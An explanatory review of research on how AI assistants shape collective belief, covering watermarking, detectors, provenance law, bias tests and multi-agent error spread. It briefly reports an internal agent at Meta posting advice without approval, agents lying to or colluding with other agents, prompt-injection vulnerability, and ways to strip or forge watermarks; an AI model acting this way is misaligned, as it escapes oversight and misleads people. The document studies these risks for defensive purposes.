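People lose nothing worth keeping when they agree because they have all learned the truth. If every patient on warfarin came to believe that ibuprofen is dangerous for them, fewer of them would bleed, but a diversity score would fall. The measure that Wright and colleagues used counts distinct claims whether they are true or false, so a model could improve its score by inventing claims.

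In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) tried to produce this kind of agreement. Around the 2024 American election, they asked 1,265 people to rate how strongly they believed true and false political statements. Participants then saw other people's responses and could change their ratings. In one group, a message from a language model replaced one of these responses. The model drew on news articles from the left, right and centre, and adapted its style to the reader.

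On a five-point scale, people who saw the model's message moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 for the rest. (One table in the paper swaps the two groups, but the text and the other results support this reading.) About 70% followed the model at least once, and they also tended to follow people whose beliefs were more accurate.

The experiment had no group with an unpersonalised model, so it doesn't show that personalisation caused the improvement. The researchers had also told the model whether each statement was true, information that an assistant can't rely on having in ordinary use. Proma and colleagues warn that a similar system without such safeguards could spread false beliefs instead. Still, the result is a good counterexample to the idea that personalisation necessarily entrenches people's existing views.

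Agreement is dangerous when people share an error, because none of them can catch it. Suppose a patient, a doctor and a pharmacist each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a drug, and their mistakes are independent. All three will be wrong together in one case in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose they all accept the answer of the same assistant, which is wrong 5% of the time. Each person's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but all three are now wrong together in 50 cases in 1,000, an increase that a single accuracy figure would not show.

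Dissent is valuable for the same reason, even when most dissenters are wrong, because somebody has to hold the better view before others can adopt it. AI summaries could discourage dissent. In an experiment with 144 people, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) found that readers conformed more to the majority when they saw AI summaries showing the percentage of commenters who agreed than when they read the comments alone.

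Wright and colleagues compared what models wrote in English about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models' claims matched the English articles clearly better for five countries and the local-language articles clearly better for none. If assistants become the usual way to learn about those countries, fewer people may encounter facts and interpretations that exist only in the local language, even if no one has rejected them.

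Questions of value need a different test, since there may be no fact for people to converge on. The test is whether people heard the opposing case before they agreed. Residents who all come to support the congestion charge after hearing the best case against it have been persuaded in the ordinary way. But if they support it because no assistant mentioned shift workers who have to drive at night, the city's debate is missing an important objection.

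### Do the two predictions conflict?

Gabriel and colleagues predicted in 2024 that assistants could both entrench people's existing views and make ideas more uniform. These effects can occur together if they apply to different questions.

The predictions conflict if they concern the same opinion among people who start out divided, because an assistant can't confirm what each side believes and also bring the two sides together. But if users already share a mistake, both predictions can hold, since agreeing with each user makes the whole group surer of the same falsehood. That case is probably the most harmful, and a study that measured only the gap between political parties would miss it.

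The evidence supports the early steps of each prediction better than the final ones. Story ideas from AI make people's stories more alike, and agreeable answers make people more certain of their views, but neither result shows that a population's beliefs have converged or split. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant and measure their beliefs for months. Qiu and colleagues think the companies that run chatbots are best placed to do this, because they already have users and can vary what the assistant tells them.

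## Have labels, reflection prompts and limits on assistants worked?

Of the remaining safeguards that Gabriel and colleagues proposed in 2024, companies have made the most progress on marking AI-generated text. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI developers' safety practices, found that Google marked Gemini's text and that OpenAI had developed a marking method but not released it. It found no text marking by Anthropic, Meta or xAI. A year later, Anthropic was marking Claude's text worldwide, and OpenAI had started to mark ChatGPT's in the European Union, where the law now requires it.

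### How a text watermark works

Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID-Text, changes only how the program chooses among the model's likely next words (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*). It adds no hidden characters. Claude uses a version of the same method.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a model that has written "The weather today was cold and…". Suppose it gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of one half each. Normally the program would pick one at random. With a simple, one-round version of SynthID-Text, it would do this:

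1. It combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a number, the seed.
2. It uses the seed to give every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. The scores look random to anyone without the key.
3. It draws two candidate words using the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random.

The full version is a knockout tournament with new scores in each round, and most of the published experiments used 30 rounds.

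To check a text, a detector with the key recalculates the scores of its words and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. In marked text with one round, the chance that a chosen word scores 1 is:

P(score of 1) = 1/2 + 1/4 × P(the two candidates differ)

If both candidates are the same word, that word scores 1 half the time. If they differ, at least one of them scores 1 three quarters of the time. In the weather example the candidates differ half the time, so the chosen word has a 62.5% chance of scoring 1. Over 200 choices like this, marked text would score about 125 points and unmarked text about 100. The total typically varies by about seven points by chance, so the difference is easy to see. Over 20 choices the difference would be 2.5 points and the typical variation 2.2, so marked and unmarked text would be hard to tell apart.

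When only one word fits, the candidates are all the same and the watermark leaves no trace. Anthropic's example is "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". The signal is therefore weakest in short factual statements, such as a one-line warning about ibuprofen and warfarin. Dathathri and colleagues add that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which leaves less room for a watermark.

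### What the Gemini trial measured

Google sent a random share of Gemini's queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared users' ratings of about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within the range expected by chance. In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and had no clear preference. Watermarking slowed one model by 0.57%.

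This is strong evidence that a watermark need not make answers worse. Critics of the European rules had feared that it would, but Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in texts under 200 tokens, or about 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

The version of SynthID-Text that Google adopted makes a model's repeated answers to the same prompt somewhat less varied, which is a drawback given concerns about homogenisation. The trial measured only whether users liked the answers, not whether a mark helped anyone judge what they read.

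### Removing a mark, and finding one

Anthropic says that light editing probably leaves some of Claude's watermark in place, while replacing every word removes it. Southern (2026) notes in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's own tests also show that editing can weaken its watermark. A propagandist can also use an open model and switch the watermark off.

A mark that survives editing can be used for forgery. Someone could take a marked answer, change a few words to make it false or offensive, and make the company's model look responsible. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) concludes that no single method meets all the legal requirements. No method produces marks that are both hard to remove and hard to forge.

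Watermarks could also cause trouble for honest writers. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press officer who used Claude only to tidy up a press release could leave an AI watermark in it. Anthropic thinks light proofreading will usually leave too few of Claude's own words to detect. But a translation by Claude carries the watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word.

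Most readers can't check text for these marks. Anthropic restricts its text detector to approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and some businesses, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. OpenAI is also giving researchers access first, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Each detector recognises only marks made with its own company's key, so a journalist with a suspicious article would have to ask several companies. Even if none of them found a mark, that would not show that a person wrote the article. The EU's code requires detectors to work together by 2 February 2027, according to PPC Land.

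Marking also depends on where the user is. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that OpenAI marks text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU, while businesses elsewhere that build on its models can opt in. If an American used ChatGPT to fill a website with false stories, OpenAI would not normally mark the text.

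### Detectors that guess from style

Without a key, a detector has to guess from the style of the writing. Gabriel and colleagues cited an OpenAI detector that caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones, according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). If one text in five were AI-written, only 42% of the texts it flagged would be AI-written. OpenAI withdrew the detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

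A watermark detector can be much more accurate if it leaves doubtful texts unclassified. Dathathri and colleagues set theirs to catch 95% of marked texts with a 1% false-alarm rate among the texts it classified. The table shows how often a flag would be correct at these rates if every AI-written text carried a mark. The 9% row uses an estimate, cited by Marchal and colleagues, of the share of American news articles written at least partly by AI.

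| Share of texts that are AI-written | OpenAI's 2023 classifier | Watermark detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 49% |
| 9% | 22% | 90% |
| 20% | 42% | 96% |

When AI text is rare, about half of even a very good detector's flags are wrong. One flag therefore doesn't prove cheating in a class where students hardly ever use AI. Style-based detectors also tend to wrongly flag some groups, such as people writing in a second language, more often than others.

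### Signed records for files

C2PA is an open standard for attaching a record of what made or edited a file, with a cryptographic signature that others can verify. Camera makers and photo-editing software also use it. Anthropic and OpenAI both add these records to supported images, and anyone can use their free checkers.

The signature is very hard to forge, but taking a screenshot or changing the file format can remove the whole record. OpenAI therefore also puts a SynthID watermark in the image itself. The combination helps when someone removes the record by accident, but as Puccetti points out, it doesn't stop a determined forger, who can remove the record from a document and then edit the watermarked text. Records are also little use for ordinary answers, because text copied from a chat window has no file to hold the record.

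### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, an extension that Ropes & Gray describes as the only change to these rules in the EU's recent revision of the Act. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

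The Act also requires visible labels. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, or AI-generated text on a matter of public interest, must disclose that AI made it. But text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, so a newspaper can print an AI-drafted article without a label if it meets those conditions. Companies also don't have to mark the results of purely assistive editing, and Puccetti notes that the Act doesn't define assistive editing.

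By August, about 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply with the rules, but it is too early to know whether publishers will follow them. One way to find out would be to repeat the inspection by Allaham and Diakopoulos, who found no disclosure on any of 200 apparently AI-written pages.

California's AI Transparency Act is narrower. It requires large providers to mark images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, but it leaves out text, so a chatbot's written advice about ibuprofen would need no mark. In October 2025 the state postponed the start of these requirements from January to August 2026.

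### Labels of origin and the truth

None of these marks shows whether a statement is true. A correct warning about warfarin from Claude carries a watermark, while a false web page that someone typed by hand does not. A patient who asks ChatGPT a question already knows that a machine wrote the answer, so a mark can't make them trust it any less. Marks can help only after the text has left the chat. For example, a search engine could use them to avoid treating ten generated pages as ten independent sources. Marks therefore address Gabriel and colleagues' worry about a polluted web, but do little about misplaced trust in an assistant.

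Visible labels affect readers, but not always in a useful way. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, showed headlines to almost 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. The label "AI-generated" made people rate headlines as less accurate whether they were true or false, so it did not help them tell the two apart. It lowered ratings about a third as much as the label "false" did. This could do harm in health, where ignoring a correct warning may be as dangerous as believing a wrong one.

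### Prompts that make people think first

Gabriel and colleagues also suggested that assistants could prompt users to think critically. They cited research in which prompts and short information-literacy videos made people better at spotting emotional manipulation and more careful about what they shared. But that research dealt with news and social media, where people decide whether to believe a post they happen to see, whereas someone who consults an assistant has asked for an answer.

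In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs meant to interrupt the habit of accepting the first suggestion. They asked 199 people to make choices about meal ingredients with advice from a simulated AI system. Some people had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice, some had to ask for it, and others had to wait for it. People in these three groups followed wrong advice less often than those who immediately saw the advice with an explanation.

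However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than those who don't, so the people most likely to accept a wrong answer may benefit least.

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether the reasoning behind statements on divisive topics was sound. People recognised flawed reasoning more often when an AI system phrased its explanation as a question than when it told them what was wrong. But the system in this experiment was always right. A question based on a mistake could lead people to the wrong conclusion and make them feel they had worked it out alone.

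ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all gained optional learning modes in 2025 that guide students with questions. Because the modes are optional, they don't annoy other users, but they mainly reach people who have already decided to make an effort. If people dislike the versions that work, companies have a reason not to impose such prompts on everyone. A sensible compromise would be for assistants to interrupt only when a mistake could be serious, for example by asking what other medicines a user takes before giving advice on a drug.

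### Political neutrality and election limits

Gabriel and colleagues proposed blocking political opinions, testing models for ideological bias and recruiting a wider range of human raters. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published tests of political bias.

In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI used about 500 prompts on 100 topics and reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts that requested the same task from opposite political sides, such as one essay for a policy and one against it. It rated 94% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's paired answers as even-handed, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

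Both companies wrote their own tests and had their own models grade the answers. Their results are hard to reconcile with Forum AI's 2026 audit, in which more than half of the answers about the American midterms failed only for a partisan lean or poor choice of sources. The results differ partly because the tests measure different things. A model can write equally good essays for both sides and still cite a partisan website when someone asks a plain question about a candidate.

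An even-handed answer will also mislead people if the evidence clearly favours one side of a factual dispute. Neither company's test measured what users believed afterwards. The best evidence on that is DeliberationBench, in which conversations with leading models left the gap between Democrats and Republicans almost unchanged.

Refusing to answer is a blunter way to stay neutral. In 2024 Google stopped Gemini from answering many questions about elections. This prevents the assistant from making mistakes about a candidate, but the voter will probably look elsewhere for an answer. In NPR's test of foreign propaganda, search pages failed completely about twice as often as chatbots, so refusals could leave some voters worse informed. Refusals make more sense for facts that change quickly or differ locally, such as polling hours, if the assistant links to the election office.

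Bans on campaign use aim instead to stop people from using an assistant to influence others. OpenAI, for example, prohibits political campaigning and lobbying with its models. Gabriel and colleagues warned that such bans depend on identifying who is responsible. Watermarks help little with this, because some, such as Claude's, contain nothing that identifies a user. A company can look for campaigns in its own records, but it can't see what people do with open models. A ban's success is also very hard to measure, since nobody can count the messages it prevented.

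### Control over memory

Limits on personalisation have mostly become settings that users control. ChatGPT, for example, lets people delete what it remembers about them or turn its memory off. These settings give users a choice about privacy, but they protect only weakly against entrenched views, because someone who enjoys agreeable answers has little reason to change them.

A patient who turns off memory to avoid biased answers about politics also stops the assistant from remembering that they take warfarin. Separate controls would be better because they would let an assistant use someone's medical history when they ask about a drug but ignore their voting history when they ask about a tax.

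The case for stricter limits is uncertain. Targeting a language model's messages at individuals made no clear difference to their attitudes in the three studies that directly tested it, and in the experiment by Proma and colleagues, a personalised model made people's beliefs more accurate. But those experiments used short exchanges. A company could test whether an assistant's memory entrenches people's views by randomly turning it off for some consenting users and comparing the two groups' beliefs after several months.

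### Teaching people to use assistants

Gabriel and colleagues wanted public education to build critical thinking as well as warn people that AI can spread falsehoods. They suggested teaching people to prompt assistants for evidence-based answers and check what they say. They thought digital literacy programmes had worked well in some circumstances, but that researchers still had to test methods such as "pre-bunking" (warning people about a misleading technique before they encounter it) against personalised assistants.

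Older lessons may not carry over to assistants. A video that teaches people to notice angry or frightening language won't help with a calm, fluent answer that gives the wrong dose. General warnings could also make people distrust correct answers, as the "AI-generated" label did.

The mistakes people made in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, such as leaving out important symptoms, suggest more specific lessons. A course could teach people to give their age, symptoms and medicines before asking for advice, and to ask which facts would change the answer. A fair trial of the course would give trained and untrained people a mix of right and wrong answers from an assistant, and count how many right and wrong answers each group accepted.

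## What changes when assistants search, write and act on their own?

Most safeguards described so far depend on a person who reads an assistant's answer and can doubt it. But assistants now run long searches and publish text by themselves, so the next reader may be another assistant. Marchal and colleagues wrote about this in March 2026.

They define an epistemic agent as a system that can pursue knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and that actively changes the information around it. The system doesn't have to hold beliefs or understand anything. A deep research agent that searches for an hour before it reports already pursues such a goal. If it also posts the report where other people and systems will find it, it meets the whole definition. They also expect agents to work as scientists, journalists, teachers and archivists, though they present most of these roles as a possible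 future. An archivist agent could do harm without stating anything false, for example by reorganising a collection so that some documents become very hard to find.

### Expected benefits and personal risks

Marchal and colleagues are hopeful that agents could help people deal with experts by explaining a doctor's jargon, checking a broker's advice for conflicts of interest and suggesting questions to ask. An agent could also argue the other side in a team that agreed too quickly. Agents could help transcribe oral traditions, which would address the 2021 complaint that training text leaves out accounts people never wrote down. The researchers did not measure any of these benefits.

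Their worry about lost skills goes beyond what the experiments on fractions and essays have tested. An agent that solves problems before its user notices them could weaken the user's curiosity, meaning their habit of spotting gaps in their own knowledge. It could also trap people in "silos" by giving them the shortest route to an answer. Someone who looks up an ibuprofen dose on a pharmacy's website may happen to see a warning about blood thinners, but they wouldn't see it if an agent returned only the dose. Agents also remain vulnerable to hidden instructions in the pages they read and to deliberately corrupted sources.

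### How one false story becomes three reports

In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent has to write a report on market sentiment. It collects social media posts, including a fictional story about a company close to collapse, and reports the story as news. Other AI systems then read the report and spread it.

Suppose two of those systems publish their own articles based on the report. An investor asks a fourth agent whether the company is safe, and the agent finds three articles on three websites, all worded differently. The agent starts with a 1% probability that the company is failing, or odds of 1 to 99, and assumes that a report of failure is ten times as likely to appear if the company is failing as if it isn't.

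One report: 1/99 × 10 = 10/99, a probability of about 9%

Three independent reports: 1/99 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1000/99, a probability of about 91%

The right answer is still 9%, because the two later articles would have appeared whether or not the story was true. If the agent sells the company's shares and the price falls, the fall may look like further evidence, though the same false story caused it. Marchal and colleagues also warn that agents could collude to publish content that seems to come from several independent sources.

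Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, states the principle exactly. If Θ is the fact in question and R is the set of reports a system already has, a new report Z adds no evidence when:

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left side is the amount of information that Z gives about Θ to someone who has already read R. An article with a new author, new wording and a new argument can still score zero. A second summary of the same document isn't always worthless, since it may include something the first one missed, but no number of summaries can contain more than the document does. In a simple statistical model, m equally reliable reports whose errors all have correlation ρ are worth this many independent ones:

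m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

If ρ is 0.7, three reports are worth 1.25 independent reports and 32 are worth only 1.4.

Bara tested this with a language model that read made-up documents and estimated a hidden value. The range calculated from one report contained the value 94% of the time. A calculation that treated 32 reports on the same document as independent gave a range that was far too narrow and contained the value only 26% of the time. The problem went away when the reports drew on enough different documents.

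### Do models notice that reports share a source?

Newspapers have long reprinted each other's stories. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that at least 19% of 200,000 English news articles were near-copies of an article from another outlet. It then gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true.

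| Model | Accepted with one report | Accepted with three identical copies | Accepted with three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and did not use the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note well, but someone had to supply it. The models had only the reports as evidence, so we should expect much lower rates for claims they have other information about.

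A program can remove copies before a model sees them, but only if it recognises them. The researchers' text-matching program caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had rewritten. Agents usually rewrite what they read, so this is a serious weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim when the three reports used different wording, and still accepted 36% when a note explained that they were rewrites of one story. Bara shows that it is impossible in general to tell from the reports alone whether they share a source, since two independent witnesses may use the same words and one source may produce very different articles.

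A model that can recognize when sources share an origin may still not use that knowledge when it weighs evidence. A single drug trial often leads to several papers. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, asked GPT-5.5 which of two papers came from a separate trial, and it answered correctly in all ten attempts for each of three treatments. When they asked it in separate calls to weigh the evidence, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation every time. An instruction to group papers by trial removed the error in two later examples. That is only a handful of cases, but the remedy is practical in medicine, where trials have registration numbers. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide for reviewers of medical evidence, already requires them to link papers from the same study.

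### When agents talk to each other

Errors can also spread through conversation between agents. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which five agents each saw part of a story about an object that moved from place to place, then had to work out together where it ended up. The experiment used recent models, including GPT-5.5. A majority of the agents found the right place in 72.5% of runs when all of them were honest, but in 14.2% when an agent that knew the final location lied about it. Part of the drop may be due to losing an honest witness, but the other agents also kept passing on the false claim after the liar had left.

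Agents can also agree on a falsehood when none of them is lying. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A vote among several models is therefore a weaker check than it would be if they made their mistakes independently.

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) studied how opinions converge on questions without a right answer, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants. They gave each of 25 agents a role, such as nurse or retiree, and an opinion, with opinions split evenly between the two sides. The agents discussed a topic for ten rounds. In a separate run, the same agents saw only their own earlier replies.

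In 98 of 108 group discussions, opinions ended up less varied than when the same agents worked alone. In 53 of the 108, every agent that still had an opinion was on the same side. The groups became more extreme on average rather than meeting in the middle. But the variance of opinions also fell by 44% when the agents worked alone, so roughly half of the convergence would have happened without any conversation. Without the solo agents for comparison, all of it would have looked like an effect of discussion.

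The researchers also tried three ways of prompting agents to keep their own views. The best one removed names, merged near-identical arguments and let an agent change its mind only if it moved the same way regardless of which side's arguments came first. It preserved more variety in 84 of 108 runs, but its main effect was to delay convergence by about a round. A simpler precaution is to collect each agent's judgement before it reads the others', because most of the loss of variety had occurred by the second round.

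These agents were small models playing characters, and about half had instructions to favour information that supported their beliefs. The results are a good reason to distrust agreement among such agents, but they don't show that people who use assistants will come to agree.

### Two incidents at work

The documented cases so far are less dramatic than the market scenario. Amazon says that in one incident on its shopping site, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company blames user error and says the cause was unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026) quotes a version of the statement that refers to "an agent" instead of an AI tool. It also cites a Financial Times report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents until someone deleted the reference. The tool's advice is a clear example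 of grounding without factuality, since it apparently came from a real source that was no longer accurate.

At Meta, an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent posted its answer on a company forum without approval. An employee followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours staff could see sensitive data they had no permission to view. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data.

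In both cases a person took the harmful step, and no second agent repeated the error. But the Meta agent put false information where others would rely on it, which is the behaviour that concerns Marchal and colleagues.

### Competence, falsifiability and virtue

Marchal and colleagues make three demands of agents, of which competence is the most familiar. They want agreed standards for each field before agents work in it unsupervised, and tests of whether an agent keeps up as facts change. An agent that learns of a new pope, for example, should also update what it believes about the Catholic Church's positions. Agents should also be able to judge how far to trust other agents. Existing benchmarks measure factual recall and citation fairly well, but the experiments on copied news and repeated trials are only early steps towards testing this judgement.

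Falsifiability means that other people can find out where a conclusion went wrong. An agent should be able to explain what evidence and tools it used, how it weighed conflicting sources and what would change its conclusion. But a model's account of its reasoning may be a plausible story written to fit the answer. Menick and colleagues' GopherCite already had a simpler version of this problem because it chose its quotation after writing its claim.

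The remaining requirement is epistemically virtuous behaviour, such as telling the truth, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and looking for evidence against one's own view. The paper bases this standard on what an agent reliably does, whatever happens inside it. It acknowledges that current models check facts mainly because their training rewards it.

### How much of the infrastructure exists?

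Even a careful agent needs a way to tell who wrote a report and where its claims came from. A label in the text isn't enough, because models give weight to a claimed source even when nothing confirms it, as *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found.

Marchal and colleagues propose cryptographic credentials that identify an agent's owner, model and permissions. In late 2026 these exist mostly as drafts and competing frameworks. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, opened a consultation that drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). An industry group has adopted an open framework, described in the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026).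 But in September the head of the FIDO Alliance, which promotes login standards, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there was still no settled way to confirm who is behind an agent. His organisation has an interest in new standards, but the unfinished drafts support his point.

Signed records of origin are more developed for images and other files, through C2PA, but they don't track a claim as one agent after another rewrites it. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a prototype that does, by storing the chain of sources behind each claim. The prototype gives no extra credit when two chains share an origin, and it withheld credit in all eight tests where it should have. However, its main test of independent sources used two Wikimedia projects, which are related to each other.

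The authors also want standard logs in which each agent records what it asked another, why, and how the other produced its answer. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine the logs. Common protocols already connect agents to data and tools, but they don't record these reasons. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, from October 2026, treats belief tracking as still missing.

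Finally, the paper proposes "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted. Libraries and medical reviewers already keep such collections, but a shared reference for agents, run by libraries and universities worldwide, is still only an idea. These institutions would have to agree on what counts as good evidence, and the paper acknowledges that this varies between cultures.

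### What the safeguards would cost

The records used to trace false stories to agents could also help a government identify a dissident who shared accurate information. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge this privacy risk. They also acknowledge that if only some material carries these records, people might use a missing record to cast doubt on something genuine.

Detailed explanations can be hard to read, and their mere presence may make people trust an answer too much, as random citations did in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. One proposed remedy is to give short answers that readers can expand. This would help a reader who already has doubts, but probably not one who never opens a source.

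An agent that encourages reflection may annoy the person it is meant to help. If someone wants to explore the flat-Earth theory, a full and friendly account could make it seem credible, while constant corrections could seem pedantic. The paper suggests adding context by default and leaving the user in control, within limits such as refusing to incite violence. It also describes a possible market in which people choose between assistants with different approaches, which would need clear labels and independent tests.

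### From citations to audit trails

The main concerns of 2021 and 2024 remain in the 2026 paper, but agents, as well as people, are now exposed to agents' mistakes.

| | 2021 taxonomy | 2024 report | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | A model gives a user a likely but false answer | A user trusts an assistant and stops questioning it | Agents repeat each other's errors |
| Dependence | Users rely too much on human-like chatbots | Users lose skills and confidence | People can no longer check whole fields of knowledge |
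| Shared beliefs | A model presents the majority view as fact | Ideas become more alike, or existing views harden | Agents with similar data form a monoculture |
| Help with checking | References for statements (added in 2022) | Cited sources | An auditable trail |

The change in the bottom row matters when an assistant retrieves the warfarin leaflet but leaves out its warning. A citation to another page wouldn't reveal the omission, but a log of every page the assistant retrieved would. The program that runs the searches can keep this log, so it doesn't depend on the model's account of its reasoning.

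Few patients would read such a log, since people rarely open even one link. It would be more useful to a pharmacist investigating a complaint, or to an auditor looking for the same omission in thousands of conversations. It would also have to include the searches that other agents ran for the assistant, because otherwise the record would end at another agent's summary.
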